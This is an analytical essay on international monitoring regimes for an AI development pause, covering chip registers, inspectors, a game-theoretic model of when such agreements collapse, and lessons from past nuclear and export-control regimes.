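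*AI 2040: Plan A* would register and inspect chip factories, chip buyers and data centers. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centers that train AI would have to enter facts such as the size of their training runs in a public database and prove that they run the code they claim to. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt the work at any time. *Introducing Plan A* expects control of new chips to be easy, because the few companies that design and make them are all in those two countries or in places that depend on them. An international body, the Consortium, would decide which methods companies may use. Amodei's proposal would add outside evaluators inside each company who see the work every day.

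Governments could remove some of these parts much more easily than others.

| Part of the regime | What it takes to remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and embedded auditors | Physical: people leave and take their equipment, probably within weeks | Recordings, and what the inspectors learned |
| Limits built into chips | Physical: whoever holds the codes unlocks the chips, or owners replace them over several years | Locked chips, if the holder refuses |
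| Registers of chips and buyers | Legal: governments repeal the duty to report | Copies of the data |
| Limits on training, research and chip production | Legal: repeal or expiry | A shortage of chips, until companies build more factories |
| International body | Legal and political: members leave or agree to dissolve it | A smaller body run by the countries that stay |
| Public acceptance that governments may halt AI development | Political only | The acceptance itself, until people change their minds |

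*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries grant access. An early monitoring regime would therefore rely mostly on inspectors, who can leave. Later it might depend on locked chips, and a country that wanted to quit would need its rival to unlock them.

### The fear that the regime lasts too long

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows through a ratchet effect. Officials take new powers in a war or a depression and give back only some of them afterwards, so government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. By then agencies have staff and supporters who defend them, courts have approved the new powers, and the public is used to them. In 1917, for instance, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control wartime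 commerce, and in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks.

Critics of the thesis can point to how far federal spending fell after the Second World War. It rose above 40% of the American economy during the war and fell to about 11% by 1948, not far above its 1940 level of just under 10%. Governments have also grown in peaceful decades, which suggests that richer and older populations explain much of the trend. Higgs cared more about governments' powers than their spending, but powers are hard to count, so his thesis is hard to test. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The United States ended wartime rationing within two years of the war, but New York still has some apartments under rent controls that began in 1943.

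A regime for AI would have its own defenders. Large companies might welcome licenses that keep out new competitors, and security agencies might want a list of every large cluster for reasons unrelated to the pause. Officials could also extend the regime without asking legislators again. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to lower the compute threshold quickly as training methods improve. They cite the European Commission's power to update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of Parliament.

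Bostrom worries that a pause might be renewed indefinitely, while Carlsmith worries more about who would hold the power to enforce it. Within one country, he thinks, a government can approve AI models much as an aviation regulator approves aircraft. The regulator doesn't build or own any planes, so its power to refuse approval doesn't give it military power.

Carlsmith thinks that keeping the power to approve advanced AI separate from the power to use it is much harder between countries, because there is no neutral third party. To judge whether a company's next model is safe, an international inspector might need to see its most valuable secrets. American officials would assume that any Chinese staff would pass those secrets to Beijing, and Chinese officials would presumably assume that American staff would do the same for Washington. The two countries could avoid this problem by sharing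 everything or by merging their work into one project, but that project would then hold both powers. Carlsmith is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain military dominance and then enforces restraint on everyone else.

He also points out that unrestrained development could concentrate power in a company or a government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group ranks concentration of power second on its list of problems, after loss of control, and he sees it as a reason to slow down. A fair assessment would therefore compare the power of a monitoring regime with the power of whoever won a race.

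Alexander thinks people exaggerate how oppressive Plan A's chip rules would be. He compares them to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but they have not created a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in strictness of regulation, and raise chip prices by a few percent. His comparison is less reassuring about how long such rules last, because the law on controlled medicines that Congress passed in 1970 is still in force.

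A regime that survives only in part could be worse than one that survives intact. Alexander concedes that a government might adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. The plan would stop companies from training new open models after 2030. To compensate, it would require them to publish their algorithms, so that companies in several countries could build comparable systems. A less idealistic government could pass the ban and skip the publication rule. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a commenter accepts that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, such as one without the rule against storing people's conversations with AI.

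### The fear that the regime ends too soon

Other critics expect the monitoring to collapse while people still need it. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* says that even the plan predicts the treaty will eventually fall apart. Gan models one way this could happen, in which two countries stop paying for an agreement because it has become too expensive to protect.

In his model, two rival countries agree to pause, but either can secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it restarts too and the result is an open race. Its time to find out is the time a secret program needs to catch up with a leader that has halted, which Gan takes from his model of a follower that copies the leader. He then assigns a value to each outcome, on an arbitrary scale:

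- Both countries pause: 2.5 for each.
- Both race: 1.0 for each.
- One advances and the other responds too late: 3.2 for the cheat and 0.6 for the country that waited.

Cheating is worth 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, its expected value is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That requires a detection rate of about 3.2% a month if they have 12 months, and about twice that if they have six.

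Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys a detection rate of at most 5.6% a month. Together, the two conditions mean the agreement works only while a secret program would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

That time shrinks even if everyone obeys the rules, because companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can do its research faster.

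| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Both countries would prefer the agreement to an open race, valued at 1.0, until month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value. Plan A's full pause is supposed to last five years.

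Gan finds that the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because this makes pausing safer and more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a secret program could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so his game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

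The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after it catches a cheat, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If two countries have equal compute but their models are six months apart, a secret program would catch up too quickly for an agreement to start at Gan's basic price for monitoring, though one could start at half that price.

Gan warns that these dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last, since he chose the values and the price of monitoring himself. The governments in this game also face milder risks than in his main scenario. With the main scenario's risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research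 gradually makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat more believable.

The table also connects the two fears. The detection rate that inspectors need doubles in two years, so an unchanged regime would become too weak, and keeping up would probably require more intrusive monitoring. Governments could slow this by capping chip production, since growth in compute drives it, but a cap would give the regime another power. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He leaves out the risk a country takes when it lets a rival's inspectors into its most sensitive sites, and that risk could make governments give up sooner.

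### What happened to four earlier regimes

**The nuclear-test network.** Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not. The treaty's preparatory organization has built its monitoring network anyway. Instruments at more than 300 stations record vibrations and sound waves or collect radioactive particles, and the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

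The network has probably lasted partly because it has other uses, such as providing data that several governments use for tsunami warnings. It also needs little cooperation from the countries it monitors, since most of its instruments work from far away. On-site inspections, which are more intrusive, are unavailable until the treaty enters into force. AI monitoring relies much more on access to buildings and records, so less of it would survive without a binding agreement.

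During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's exports. They dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but kept their national controls while they negotiated a replacement. In 1996 they set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, with Russia among the founding members. The lists of controlled goods and the licensing offices survived, but each government now decides on its own exports and the other members cannot veto them.

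The American law behind these controls expired in August 1994, but President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. Presidents renewed such emergencies for most of the next 24 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. When the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it could act quickly because the export control system still existed.

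**Inspections in Iraq.** After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors destroyed Iraqi weapons and set up long-term monitoring with cameras and tagged equipment. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The Security Council created a new inspection body in December 1999, which recruited and trained staff while it waited for access. Inspections resumed within three weeks of a new Council resolution in November 2002.

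The inspectors could therefore regain their access quickly, but they could not make governments wait for their results. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An organization can also outlast both its access and its purpose, as the inspection body did when the Security Council kept it open until 2007, four years after its last inspections in Iraq.

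Under a 2015 agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency used cameras and electronic seals to monitor Iran's nuclear program, including workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. Returning inspectors can count the centrifuges they are shown, but they can't be sure how many Iran made without monitoring.

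A chip register could have a similar gap if countries stopped updating it for two years. Inspectors might fill in more of it, because a few factories make most AI chips and keep sales records. But they would still have some doubt about where the chips had gone, and a second pause would start with less trust than the first.

### Which choices a surviving regime keeps open

A monitoring regime that outlasts a pause makes it much easier to pause again. Governments would already know where the chips are, and trained inspectors could return to data centers in weeks. If the regime lapsed, governments might need years to rebuild it, and after a long gap they might never recover a complete record of the chips. But a surviving regime could also take choices away. A company might never again be free to start a large training run without permission, and a country might be unable to leave the regime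 if a rival can halt its chips.

Expiry dates can protect the freedom to train, but if the limits and the monitoring expire together, the means to pause again are lost too. The terms of the 2015 agreement with Iran avoided this by setting different dates. Its main limits on enrichment were to last 15 years, the monitoring of centrifuge parts 20, and the monitoring of uranium production 25. An AI agreement could similarly let the limits on training expire after a year unless legislators renewed them, but keep the chip register for ten years. Legislators would also have to bar the use of emergency powers to bypass these dates. Even then, the dates would not help if a country left the agreement early, as the United States did with the Iran agreement.

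Separation of powers is most relevant to the fear that enforcement will concentrate power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, along with transparency requirements and expiry dates. For instance, the body that approves training runs could be barred from owning chips or operating models, and a different body could decide how to respond to violations. But dividing authority slows the response. In Gan's model, a two-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by eight months. Governments might therefore let inspectors order a brief halt on their own and require another body to confirm it.

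The data a register holds affects what officials can do with it after the pause. A list of large clusters, with their owners and locations, would be enough to begin another pause and would not reveal what anyone had asked a chatbot. Collecting little data also makes it easier for countries to admit inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the Iraq inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, which gave other governments a reason to distrust inspectors.

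Narrow data is inadequate if governments want to do more than switch development on or off. Counting chips can show that a data center is idle, but not whether the next model is safe to train. A regime that collected only chip counts would make it easy to stop development again but do little to help anyone restart it gradually. To approve each step of a restart, inspectors would need to know much more about the models, which is the information companies and governments most want to keep from them.
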